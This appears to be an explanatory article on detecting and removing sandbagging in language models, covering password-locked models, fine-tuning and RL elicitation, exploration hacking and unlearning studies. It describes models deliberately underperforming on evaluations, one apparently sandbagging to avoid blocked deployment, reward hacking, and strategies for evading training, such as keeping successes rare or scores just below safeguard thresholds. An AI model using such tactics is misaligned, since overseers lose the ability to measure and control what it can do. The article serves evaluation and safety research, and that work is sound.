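# Finding hidden capabilities in AI models by fine-tuning and by examining their internals

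## What a hidden capability is and how one can look for it

A hidden capability is something an AI model can do but does not show in an evaluator's test. The term is used mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and government institutes test these models for dangerous skills, such as helping to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the scores inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. If the test misses a skill, the model may be released with weaker safeguards than it needs. Researchers look for missed skills mainly by training the model on the task and testing it again, or by examining the numbers the model computes with and sometimes changing them to see what happens.

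Suppose a model could get 70% of the questions right on a hard chemistry test but underperforms and gets only 30%. An evaluator who sees only the 30% score needs another way to find out that the model can do better.

### Why a model might score 30

The simplest explanation for a low score is that the evaluator asked the question badly. The wording and format of the prompt, the text a language model is given, can change how well the model does. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models were able to answer better, and a different prompt would have raised their score if someone had thought to try it.

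Training may also have suppressed the ability. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, and some also apply unlearning, which is training meant to delete a body of knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which such techniques only hid the knowledge, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) brought it back. Evaluators can easily spot a refusal in the transcript. Shallow unlearning is harder to detect because the model may give wrong answers, much as a model without the knowledge would.

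A model sandbags when it scores below its ability on an evaluation while keeping the ability. The word comes from competitive sport, where it means playing below one's level to gain an advantage later. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add that the shortfall must be strategic and that either the developer or the model itself may cause it. A developer might want to avoid rules that restrict the deployment of capable models, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare with Volkswagen hiding the high emissions of its cars. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model itself seemed to sandbag. The model, whose stated goal was to advance mathematics, did worse once it learned that scoring above 50% would block its deployment. Because the situation was staged, the result leaves open what deployed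 models do.

The boundary with suppression is unclear. A failed attempt at unlearning can leave a model that underperforms on tests but still has the skill, and an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI intended that result.

A model that fails a task may simply lack the ability, but an evaluator usually can't confirm this. Greenblatt and colleagues explain why with two informal definitions. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. To show that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable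 prompt, including those nobody has tried. On the same account, a capability is hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that brings it out, so it can be hidden from an outside auditor but plain to the developer.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project based largely at the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of them sandbagging, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. The rules barred the honest models from scoring more than five percentage points below the models they were made from, because the organisers had no reliable way to verify that a weakened model had lost an ability, and so could not vouch for the honesty of a model that had got much worse.

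Greenblatt and colleagues' definition covers only abilities that a prompt can bring out. It excludes abilities that appear only after further training, even though anyone with access to train the model could bring them out and use them. A broader definition includes these abilities, but it raises the difficult question of whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

### Could it, and would it

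A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried. A propensity evaluation, sometimes called an alignment evaluation, tests whether the model would do it by default. For example, Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, distinguishes whether a model could copy itself onto other computers if it were actively trying from whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

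Safety decisions start with what a model could do, and a deliberately simplified scheme from Hubinger shows why. Developers test for dangerous capabilities, and if the results suggest that the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it were trying to, they train it. They need to ask whether it would cause one only if it might be able to. Taylor and colleagues note that developers already widely use capability evaluations to trigger conditional safety plans, in which extra precautions take effect once a model reaches a certain level of skill.

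In a scheme like this, a falsely low capability score ends the inquiry by making the propensity evaluation seem unnecessary. Sandbagging is therefore a peculiar problem, because the model's propensities distort the measurement of its capabilities.

Hubinger argues against relying mainly on tests of whether a model would do something harmful, because good behaviour is easy to fake. A model that can detect that it is being evaluated can give whatever answers make it look safe. He thinks it is much harder for a model to keep failing at a task while being trained on that same task. However, such training informs the evaluator only about the model's ability. If a model builds weapons after being trained to do so, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it would have built them unasked.

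### What is inside a model, and what one can do to it

A language model consists of many numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for calculating with them. The largest models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Training adjusts the weights, but ordinary use doesn't change them.

Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text, so they change with every prompt. The model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this running total to a highway because every layer reads from it and writes back to it.

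Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies examples of correct answers, and training adjusts the weights until the model produces similar ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Hubinger wants to use RL because evaluators can sometimes recognise a good answer that they could not have written themselves. But RL needs some successful attempts to reward.

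Evaluators often don't touch the original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them as they are and trains a small add-on, an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin tables with far fewer numbers than W, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. For a model with 8 billion weights the smallest such adapter has about 3 million. Thinking Machines found that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, and in RL even at its smallest size. An evaluator can train an adapter, run the test and take the adapter off again, and the original model is exactly what it was.

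Elicitation is any method, even one as simple as rewording the prompt, meant to bring out a model's best performance on a task. In fine-tuning elicitation, the evaluator trains the model on a task and then measures how well it does that task. This is called on-distribution training if the training examples are of the same kind as the test questions. In Hubinger's example, the evaluator randomly splits a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. The test questions are then of a familiar kind, but the model hasn't seen their answers.

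A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property, such as deception. They collect activations from texts they have labelled honest or dishonest and find the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two groups. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a probe picks up correlations. What it detects may play no part in causing the model's behaviour.

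Another difficulty is that a single number inside a model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a very large dictionary. They hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. The rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one whose initial training used a tenth as much computing power.

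In activation steering, the researcher changes the activations while the model runs, typically by adding a particular pattern of numbers, and watches how the behaviour changes. This can give evidence about causes that a probe cannot, because a probe only reads the activations.

Internals-based auditing means drawing conclusions about a model by reading or altering its activations or weights. Fine-tuning also alters weights, so the distinction is not sharp, but fine-tuning elicitation trains the model on the task itself, and the internal methods skip that training. Some of them still need a test with known answers. For instance, Tice and colleagues add random noise to a model's weights and measure the share of multiple-choice questions it gets right. Noise should almost never help a model that is already performing as well as it can, so a marked improvement suggests that the noise has disrupted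 whatever was lowering the score.

### Models with a known secret

Suppose the evaluator with the 30 uses a probe and it finds nothing suspicious. The model may be honest, or the probe may be bad. Nobody knows whether an ordinary model is hiding an ability, so nobody can check whether the probe is right. Greenblatt and colleagues add that there are only a few known natural cases where the usual methods failed to bring out an ability the model had, far too few for a systematic study.

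So researchers build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw so that others can check whether their tests find it. The name comes from biology, where researchers study a few convenient species, such as the fruit fly, and apply what they learn to other species.

The usual model organism for hidden capabilities is the password-locked model, which performs well only when its prompt contains a particular string and otherwise performs like a weaker model. Taylor and colleagues give an example from a model they called Cedar. The question lists a clarinet, a couch, a flute, four chairs, five trombones and several other things, and asks how many are musical instruments. Cedar gives the correct answer, 11, when the prompt includes the password, and answers 8 when it doesn't.

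The password lets the researchers show that the ability is hidden and not lost. A model that counts badly might have forgotten how to count, but if it counts well as soon as a meaningless string appears, it must have had the skill all along. For their contest, Taylor and colleagues required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, by a statistically significant margin. The password could not contain any information about how to do the task, because a hint could give the model an ability it didn't already have.

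The password also gives a yardstick. Recovery is the share of the gap between hidden and full performance that a method closes:

recovery = (score after elicitation − hidden score) / (full score − hidden score)

The model described at the beginning has a hidden score of 30 and a full score of 70. If it scores 66 after some training, recovery is (66 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 36/40, or 90%.

Recovery can exceed 100%. If the model had scored 74, recovery would be 110%, probably because the training taught it something beyond what it was hiding. Recovery is also noisy when the gap is small. On a test of 100 questions, luck alone can easily move a score by four points, which changes recovery by 10 percentage points when the gap is 40 points and by 40 percentage points when the gap is 10.

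More important, the formula needs the full score, which only someone with the password can measure. If an evaluator trains an ordinary model and its score rises from 30 to 66, they cannot tell whether it has gone 90% of the way to 70 or 60% of the way to 90. Recovery can therefore be calculated only for models whose full score is known, and a method that does well on them may not do as well on others. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from a model that came to sandbag on its own.

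### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

If training raises the score from 30 to 66, the reason it was 30 may not matter much for the decision about safeguards, because the evaluator now has a better number to act on. This approach is removal, which means getting rid of the underperformance, whatever caused it. Detection is harder because it means determining whether a given model was sandbagging in the first place. A detector can miss a sandbagging model or wrongly flag an honest one.

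Training can also improve honest models, so it is easy to mistake one for a sandbagging model. Improvement in a model that was hiding nothing is called benign uplift. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model in their contest. It also raised the score of a small model that they knew to be honest by 10 percentage points on one group of reasoning tasks.

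Something close to that happened to a model called Yew, a copy of that same small honest model padded with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team hunting for sandbaggers expected more from a model that size and found its clumsy mistakes suspicious, for example when it repeated commands that had already failed. They put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. That number is probably inflated, because the rules of the contest rewarded confident answers, but the team still mistook a weak model for a sandbagging one.

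One response is to give up on detection and run elicitation training on every model before testing it. In its summary of the contest, the team leans toward this approach and suggests that removing sandbagging may be more tractable than detecting it. The team still sees a use for detection, both to gather evidence on whether models scheme at all and to check whether the elicitation worked. That check matters because when elicitation training fails on a sandbagging model, the model still scores 30, the same as an honest weak model would.

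## The case that training shows what a model can do

Training every model on a task before testing it makes sense only if the training usually works on a model that is holding back. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave a reason to expect that it does. When a model deliberately fails a task, it makes exactly the errors that training on the task corrects. Training doesn't change a model that only pretends to have good intentions, because that model makes no errors.

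### Why feigned weakness is hard to keep up

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the answers in the training examples. It does this through gradient descent, which calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that would.

Suppose one of the examples is a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. If p is the probability the model gives to B, then

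loss = −ln p

Suppose two models can both work out that the correct answer is B. An honest model might give B a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1, while a sandbagging model might give it 0.05, for a loss of about 3. Each model computes a raw score for every option before converting the scores to probabilities, and gradient descent pushes up B's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of B. This factor is 0.1 for the honest model and 0.95 for the sandbagging one, so training corrects a model more strongly the more thoroughly it sandbags.

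Training doesn't put the same pressure on feigned good intentions. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with sabotage, a model with no interest in sabotage and one waiting for a safer opportunity will both refuse. Because they give the same answers, they have the same loss, so gradient descent doesn't favor one over the other. This is why Hubinger expects a deceptive model to find it "quite tricky" to sandbag under such training and "quite easy" to look aligned.

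The argument leaves open what changes inside the sandbagging model. Roger and Greenblatt, two of the researchers who later tested it, write that gradient descent might alter the model's motives, its understanding of the world or something else. The model might also cooperate with the training and do its best on the examples, in which case its motives might hardly change. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, models sandbagged because their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, told them to. Training brought out their abilities by making them worse at following the system prompt in general, without giving them an aversion to sandbagging. That is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do.

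### What an evaluator has to assume

Hubinger sorts evaluations into four kinds and asks what an evaluator has to take for granted in order to trust each of them.

The most common kind of evaluation tests the model as it is, without training it on the task. Examples include giving it a school exam and checking how easily a jailbreak works on it. The evaluator has to assume that the model isn't gaming the test, since no training process penalises it for a wrong answer. Hubinger does not think this assumption will hold for advanced models. To game a test, a model would need to notice that someone is testing it, but he thinks it has the advantage there because recognising something is often easier than faking it. In an example he borrows from the researcher Paul Christiano, a model could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored.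 The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but no evaluator could put them into a fake scenario.

An evaluator can also train the model on the task with reinforcement learning (RL) before testing it. Hubinger imagines training a model in a sealed-off environment to rent cloud computers and train other models on them, then counting how often it succeeds. The evaluator must assume the model is not exploration hacking, which means never trying the behaviour that would earn a reward, leaving RL nothing to reinforce.

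If correct examples exist, the evaluator can use on-distribution supervised training. The model's own outputs then don't determine which answers it trains on, so exploration hacking is no longer a concern. The remaining concern is gradient hacking, in which a model thinks in ways that influence how training changes it. Hubinger considers gradient hacking so difficult that evaluators can probably rely on tests that use this training "until we are well into the superhuman capability regime".

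The last kind of evaluation would rely on understanding the model's internals. Hubinger puts three question marks where its assumption should go, because nobody yet knows how to reliably measure how well we understand a model. He still wants such evaluations because training on a task shows only what a model can do, and he sees no other candidate for a trustworthy test of what it would do by default.

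### Testing the argument on password-locked models

Hubinger's case was purely theoretical. The following year, Greenblatt and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning password-locked models without using the password.

The locked models had 7 billion weights and came from the DeepSeek and Mistral families. Without the password, they answered like a weaker model from the Pythia family, which had only 1 billion weights for every task but one. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" There were four main tasks:

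- writing programs to solve 3,837 coding problems;
- solving 12,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics;
- explaining what was wrong with 3,726 pieces of faulty code;
- answering 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

For supervised fine-tuning on code and mathematics, the researchers used answers written by GPT-4, a much stronger model. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a single letter does and is harder to memorise.

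This result has held up on larger models. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) fine-tuned eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions about school science, average recovery ranged from 90% to 103%. The gaps to be closed were at least 77 percentage points, so chance can't account for much of the recovery.

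Greenblatt and colleagues found one task, involving faulty code, where models fine-tuned on good demonstrations still scored well below what they reached with the password. The researchers had used RL to make the hidden ability as strong as possible, and the models couldn't match it by imitating the reference explanations. When the researchers trained them instead on answers as good as those the hidden ability produced, the models recovered nearly all of it. The quality of the demonstrations can therefore limit what fine-tuning finds, and an evaluator who doesn't know the full score would have no way to notice.

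More surprisingly, the effects of training on one subject often spread to others. Evaluators may have good demonstrations for only some of the things a model can do, so the researchers trained the model on 512 examples from a single subject and tested it on the others. In mathematics, this worked about as well as training on all the subjects together, usually even when each subject had its own password. The effects also carried over between mathematics and programming. On MMLU, the method worked better for some subjects than for others. Greenblatt and colleagues think "give correct answers" may be a more natural rule for a model to pick up than "give correct answers in biology". However, the locks with several passwords were leakier than those with one, so those experiments are a weaker test.

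The trigger doesn't have to be a string of words either. One model did mathematics well in English but badly in Spanish, where it also had to write formulas in a different notation. A few correct solutions in Spanish were enough to make it do well there, although its makers had used no correct solutions in that format when locking it.

All these models had learned their skills first and acquired the lock later, through fine-tuning, so it would not be very surprising if more fine-tuning could remove it. The team therefore built tiny models, with 18 million weights, for a toy task of applying a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some of these had the lock from the beginning of their training. Training unlocked them too, and although they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as the models that acquired the lock later, the number was still small.

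Roger and Greenblatt call the results a "moderate update" against the idea that scheming models could sandbag effectively on tasks like these once evaluators take countermeasures, which seems about right. The experiments show that gradient descent can do what Hubinger expected of it, and with few resources, when the model can already produce good answers easily and the evaluator has some good examples.

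### When good answers are scarce

An evaluator may not have good demonstrations, especially for a model that is better at the task than any available human. Greenblatt and colleagues tried replacing the good demonstrations with answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own full ability, and adding more of these demonstrations did not fix the problem. They note that this weakens the conclusions one can draw from an evaluation Anthropic published in 2024, which tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

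The RL experiments used no good demonstrations, only a grader that marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on 64 of the best answers, and repeated the cycle 50 times, for a total of 32,000 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faulty code, as did a second method that trained the model on pairs of its own answers, one better than the other.

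RL was much less successful in mathematics. A model that imitates Pythia-1B hardly ever solves a competition problem, so there was rarely a correct answer to reward. The researchers also tried models that produced random text when the password was missing. As they expected, these models gave no good answers for RL to reinforce. Starting with a few demonstrations of middling quality helped, and RL then often reached a high score in fewer steps. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that RL may have less to reinforce in a real case, because their weak models had learned to imitate good answers, if poorly, and so already showed some of the right behaviour.

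Later work supports combining SFT and RL. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) studied sandbagging models whose supervisors could not fully check their work in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. SFT and RL together reliably brought out the models' abilities. According to a summary by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, neither method was reliable by itself. RL alone almost always ended in reward hacking, where the model learned to satisfy the grader without doing better work. SFT alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. The success of the combined training also depended on the models being unable to tell training from deployment.

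Greenblatt and colleagues got a surprising result from a sanity check. They trained locked models on answers from the weak model that the locked models already imitated. This should have made no difference, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was largest when the model trained repeatedly on a handful of weak answers. In a follow-up experiment, they trained a locked model for 200 steps on weak answers to just two mathematics problems, and it then did better on other problems.

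The team looked into several explanations and did not find one that fully satisfied them:

- Any training disturbs the weights, and the lock might break before the ability does. The team's tests suggested that random disturbance was not the main cause.
- Learning to watch for a password might make a model behave oddly. But the effect also appeared in models that had simply learned to imitate a weak model, without any password.
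- A weak answer can contain stretches that a strong model would also have written, and training on those might strengthen the hidden behaviour. When the researchers removed this influence, the effect shrank by about half.

A commenter on the team's write-up suggested another explanation, that heavy repetition might lead the model to store the few weak answers as exceptions and go back to its original way of answering everything else. This would fit the finding that the effect fades as the number of weak answers grows, but it remains a conjecture, and one of the researchers replied that he was not sure how it would work.

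Two poor solutions can't have taught the model much mathematics, so the improvement is good evidence that the ability was already there. The improvement is also a reason to be careful with the main results. If almost any training weakens the password lock, part of the recovery might come from a quirk of password-locked models that other sandbagging models would not share. Greenblatt and colleagues think this can account for only a small part of the recovery, because the effect was small and was strongest with four times as many passes through the examples as they used for good demonstrations.

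### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Greenblatt and colleagues had not tried to make their models resist clever prompts, so their experiments couldn't show whether fine-tuning was better than prompting. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared the two, along with activation steering, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using programming tasks and questions related to weapons of mass destruction. They tested password-locked models and what they called circuit-broken models, which also need a password but tend to produce incoherent text without it.

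Le and colleagues summarise the outcome as prompting and fine-tuning both being able to bring out hidden abilities and steering being unable to, though their own experiments largely reversed the finding on steering for multiple-choice questions. Hidden abilities were harder to bring out in programming, where fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken model but prompting did not. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that evaluators who can fine-tune a model should do so.

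Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied the same two kinds of model and got less clear-cut results. They tested two prompting methods. The first, few-shot prompting, puts solved examples into the prompt, here five. In the second, prefilling, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. "Base" and "instruct" are the Mistral model before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

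| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| SFT with a LoRA adapter | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| SFT of all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

On both password-locked models, both prompting methods did much better than both fine-tuning methods. Fine-tuning did better only on the circuit-broken instruct model, and only slightly. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs. For the password-locked base model, the 28% in the table is an average over five runs with a spread of 17 points.

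This is hard to reconcile with the near-complete recovery that Le and colleagues report for fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. The number of training examples may partly explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues were interested in methods that need few examples, and elsewhere in their paper they compare training on four with training on sixteen. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. If the number of examples is the reason, fine-tuning itself is sound, but an evaluator who uses too few can get a lower score than a good prompt would have given.

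Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models that had no lock and were following an instruction to underperform. No method was best for all of them. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on general-knowledge questions from 27% to 73%, while fine-tuning all its weights raised it to 64% on average. For Mistral-24B, the same kind of prompt lowered the score from 24% to 16%, while fine-tuning raised it to 68%. It is therefore sensible for evaluators to try both methods and keep the higher score.

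Le and colleagues found a more serious exception. They built their own circuit-broken model, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The ability was still there, since the model scored within four percentage points of the original when given the password. Niyigaba and colleagues had reached 58% accuracy by fine-tuning one of the circuit-broken models from *The Elicitation Game*, so circuit-broken models evidently differ in how hard they are to unlock. But Le and colleagues' clear failure shows that Hubinger's argument describes a strong tendency that has exceptions.

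### An estimate from above

All the experiments so far involved models that someone had made to underperform. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied unlearning, where the developer wants the knowledge to be gone. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove knowledge of biology that could be misused. They saved the model at eight stages of each method and added one model that another team had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five ways of searching for prompts and six ways of tampering with activations or weights.

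The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After unlearning, the best version from each method answered between 24% and 32% correctly, which is close to guessing. The strongest prompts raised accuracy to between 27% and 39%. For seven of the eight methods, the strongest form of tampering raised it to between 57% and 71%, the top of which is as good as the original.

Fine-tuning was especially effective. It needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The exception was TAR, where only one of nine fine-tuning attempts gained more than 10 points. But TAR had also badly damaged the model, which scored about 1 out of 10 on a test of written answers, compared with about 8 for the original model.

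The examples in these fine-tuning attacks were biology papers, so a little of the gain may come from new learning. But a model that had lost its knowledge of biology would be unlikely to get most of the way back to 70% in 16 steps, so the simpler explanation is that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge.

Che and colleagues also asked whether evaluators can use fine-tuning to anticipate what undiscovered prompts could make a model do. This matters even when users can only prompt the model, because nobody can try every prompt. There are more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt searches.

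In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about this work, Casper (2025) says that evaluators who want a conservative estimate of what prompts could extract from a model should fine-tune it, even if the public will never be able to. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will have to bear.

The score after fine-tuning is still only an estimate of the most that prompting could achieve. The best score an evaluator's prompts have reached is a lower limit on what the model can do. The score after fine-tuning would be a true upper limit if no possible prompt could beat it. Che and colleagues found that the best prompt they tried scored no higher than fine-tuning in 64 of 65 cases, but a prompt they didn't try might score higher.

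The team could partly test this, because the UK AI Security Institute had its own method of attacking models through prompts, which most of the team had no access to. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that method on 60 of the 65 models, so one new kind of prompt raised the number of exceptions from one to five. These counts can't be treated as probabilities for other models, because all 65 were variants of one fairly small model, Llama-3-8B, and many were just earlier and later stages of the same unlearning run. The team found a similar pattern when it tried to make nine other models comply with harmful requests, but those were also versions of Llama-3-8B.

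In his talk, Casper went further and said that fine-tuning has worked at least as well as any other method for bringing out a harmful ability, even one hidden behind an unknown trigger. The password-locked models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested are a counterexample, at least for fine-tuning as they did it. The base model scored 39% with fine-tuning and 19 points higher with five solved examples in the prompt instead, so an evaluator who used the fine-tuning score as an upper estimate would have set it too low.

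Evaluators can catch some failures of this kind themselves. If any prompt gets a higher score than the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning was too weak and its result can't be used as an upper estimate. If prompts had also failed on the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, this check would not have helped, because both scores would have been low. Only someone with the password would have known that the model could do better.

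## The case that training can miss a hidden capability

The training that Le and colleagues used failed to unlock the circuit-broken model's ability, even though the model wasn't deliberately resisting it. Other ordinary failures can lower the scores of honest models too, so an evaluator should consider them before suspecting a model of deception.

### Ordinary ways for training to fail

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has a ceiling even when it works. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an analysis of how models might do badly on purpose, an evaluator with good examples can count on reaching

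score after training = min(level of the examples, the model's ability to imitate them)

Suppose an evaluator trains a model on the moves of chess grandmasters. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably couldn't play that well before the training either. If it now plays like a grandmaster, it may have been able to play better than one all along, and the training wouldn't reveal this because it only taught the model to match grandmasters' moves.

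A model can also be bad at imitating experts but good at their job. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that fails to break into computers after training on the work of human hackers, but could succeed if it divided up the problem in its own way. In practice, AI agents work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they run the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts do. In the arcade game Q*bert, an algorithm that learned by trial and error found a bug that let it score points without the skills human players rely on. Training on expert play would not have revealed this way of scoring.

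There may also be too few good examples to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions, and an evaluator is unlikely to have that many worked examples of a month-long research project. Examples are also hard to get for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Redwood Research notes that such chains are too expensive to get from anywhere except another reasoning model.

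Splitting tasks at random into training and test sets gives an evaluator limited protection when there are only a few tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model deliberately underperforms only on the task of secretly cooperating with other AIs, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half and the model is never trained on it. Training on one task sometimes improves performance on others, but the evaluator can't rely on that if the model has a particular reason to hide this capability.

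Even if the task is in the training half, training may give the model only a slight push to stop sandbagging. In the earlier example, an honest answer had a loss of about 0.1 and a sandbagged answer a loss of about 3. A model that sandbags on one question in a thousand has an average loss of 0.103, compared with 0.1 for an honest model. A short training run could easily fail to remove that difference, and the question the model still sandbags on might be a dangerous one.

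During SFT, the model also predicts each next word of a text that someone else wrote, whereas in the test it continues its own text. Redwood Research warns that models may be able to tell the difference. A model could then learn to imitate the examples and still hold back when it writes its own answers. Evaluators can check whether a model predicts expert answers accurately but writes poor ones, which would be a reason for suspicion.

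Gradient descent may be unable to bring out some abilities. For example, a future model might carry a running memory from step to step and be able to learn a new job over a month of doing it. It might have gained this ability by becoming good at learning over a few days and then extending the skill, without ever training on a month-long task. Gradient descent tends to fail when it has to trace an error back through a very long chain of steps, so an evaluator couldn't train the model to display the ability, and the model could easily withhold it. This scenario is speculative because developers may never build such a model.

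### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Without good examples, evaluators have to use reinforcement learning (RL), which depends on the model's own attempts. A model could exploit this by exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this as almost never producing the behaviour that the trainer wants to reinforce, despite being able to. RL stalls in the same way when the model is unable to produce the behaviour.

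Jang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular form of RL for reasoning models. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares them with one another. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

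Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward μ is 0.125 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.35, so the success has an advantage of about 2.5 and each failure about −0.35. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

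To keep an ability hidden, then, a model has to make success rare enough. Suppose it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and the evaluator can afford 10,000. The chance of seeing no success is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. Even with some luck, the evaluator would probably see a single success in one of 1,250 groups, and the other 1,249 would teach the model nothing. It would take about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of even one success. A careless model is much easier to train. If it slips up and succeeds once in 20 attempts, about a third of all groups contain a success.

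Redwood Research expects an ability to be easy to hide like this when the model knows exactly which action would earn the reward and that action looks nothing like a failed attempt. Suppose a model discovered an unknown security flaw in Linux while training on the system's code and wants to save it for later. In a test of its hacking ability, it only has to avoid using the flaw, and random variation in its answers is very unlikely to produce an attack that uses it. Hiding is harder when near misses resemble successes, because reinforcing a near miss also makes success more likely. It is also harder for a model that doesn't know which approach works, since it may stumble on the right one.

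Jang and colleagues describe a subtler possibility, in which the model lets its score rise but keeps it below the level that would trigger extra safeguards. The evaluator would see a normal-looking learning curve and might conclude that the training had worked.

### Where RL failed to restore the ability

RL had recovered most of the hidden performance in several of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, but their models weren't using any strategy against it. Jang and colleagues studied models that were. All were versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, and the results differed from one setting to another:

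- On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, a model that was merely following an instruction to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps. A more stubborn one stayed well below that level for over 500 steps.
- On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, two models started at about 25%, the score of random guessing. RL raised one of them to over 50%, while the other didn't improve.
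- On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, models held back only when the prompt contained a sign that it came from a safety test. One passed about 65% of the tests without that sign and about 20% with it. RL doubled or tripled the low score of a weakly locked version but barely moved that of a strongly locked one.
- On biology questions with a search tool, a model improved when there was no sign of a test and got worse when there was one, although the training rewarded correct answers either way.

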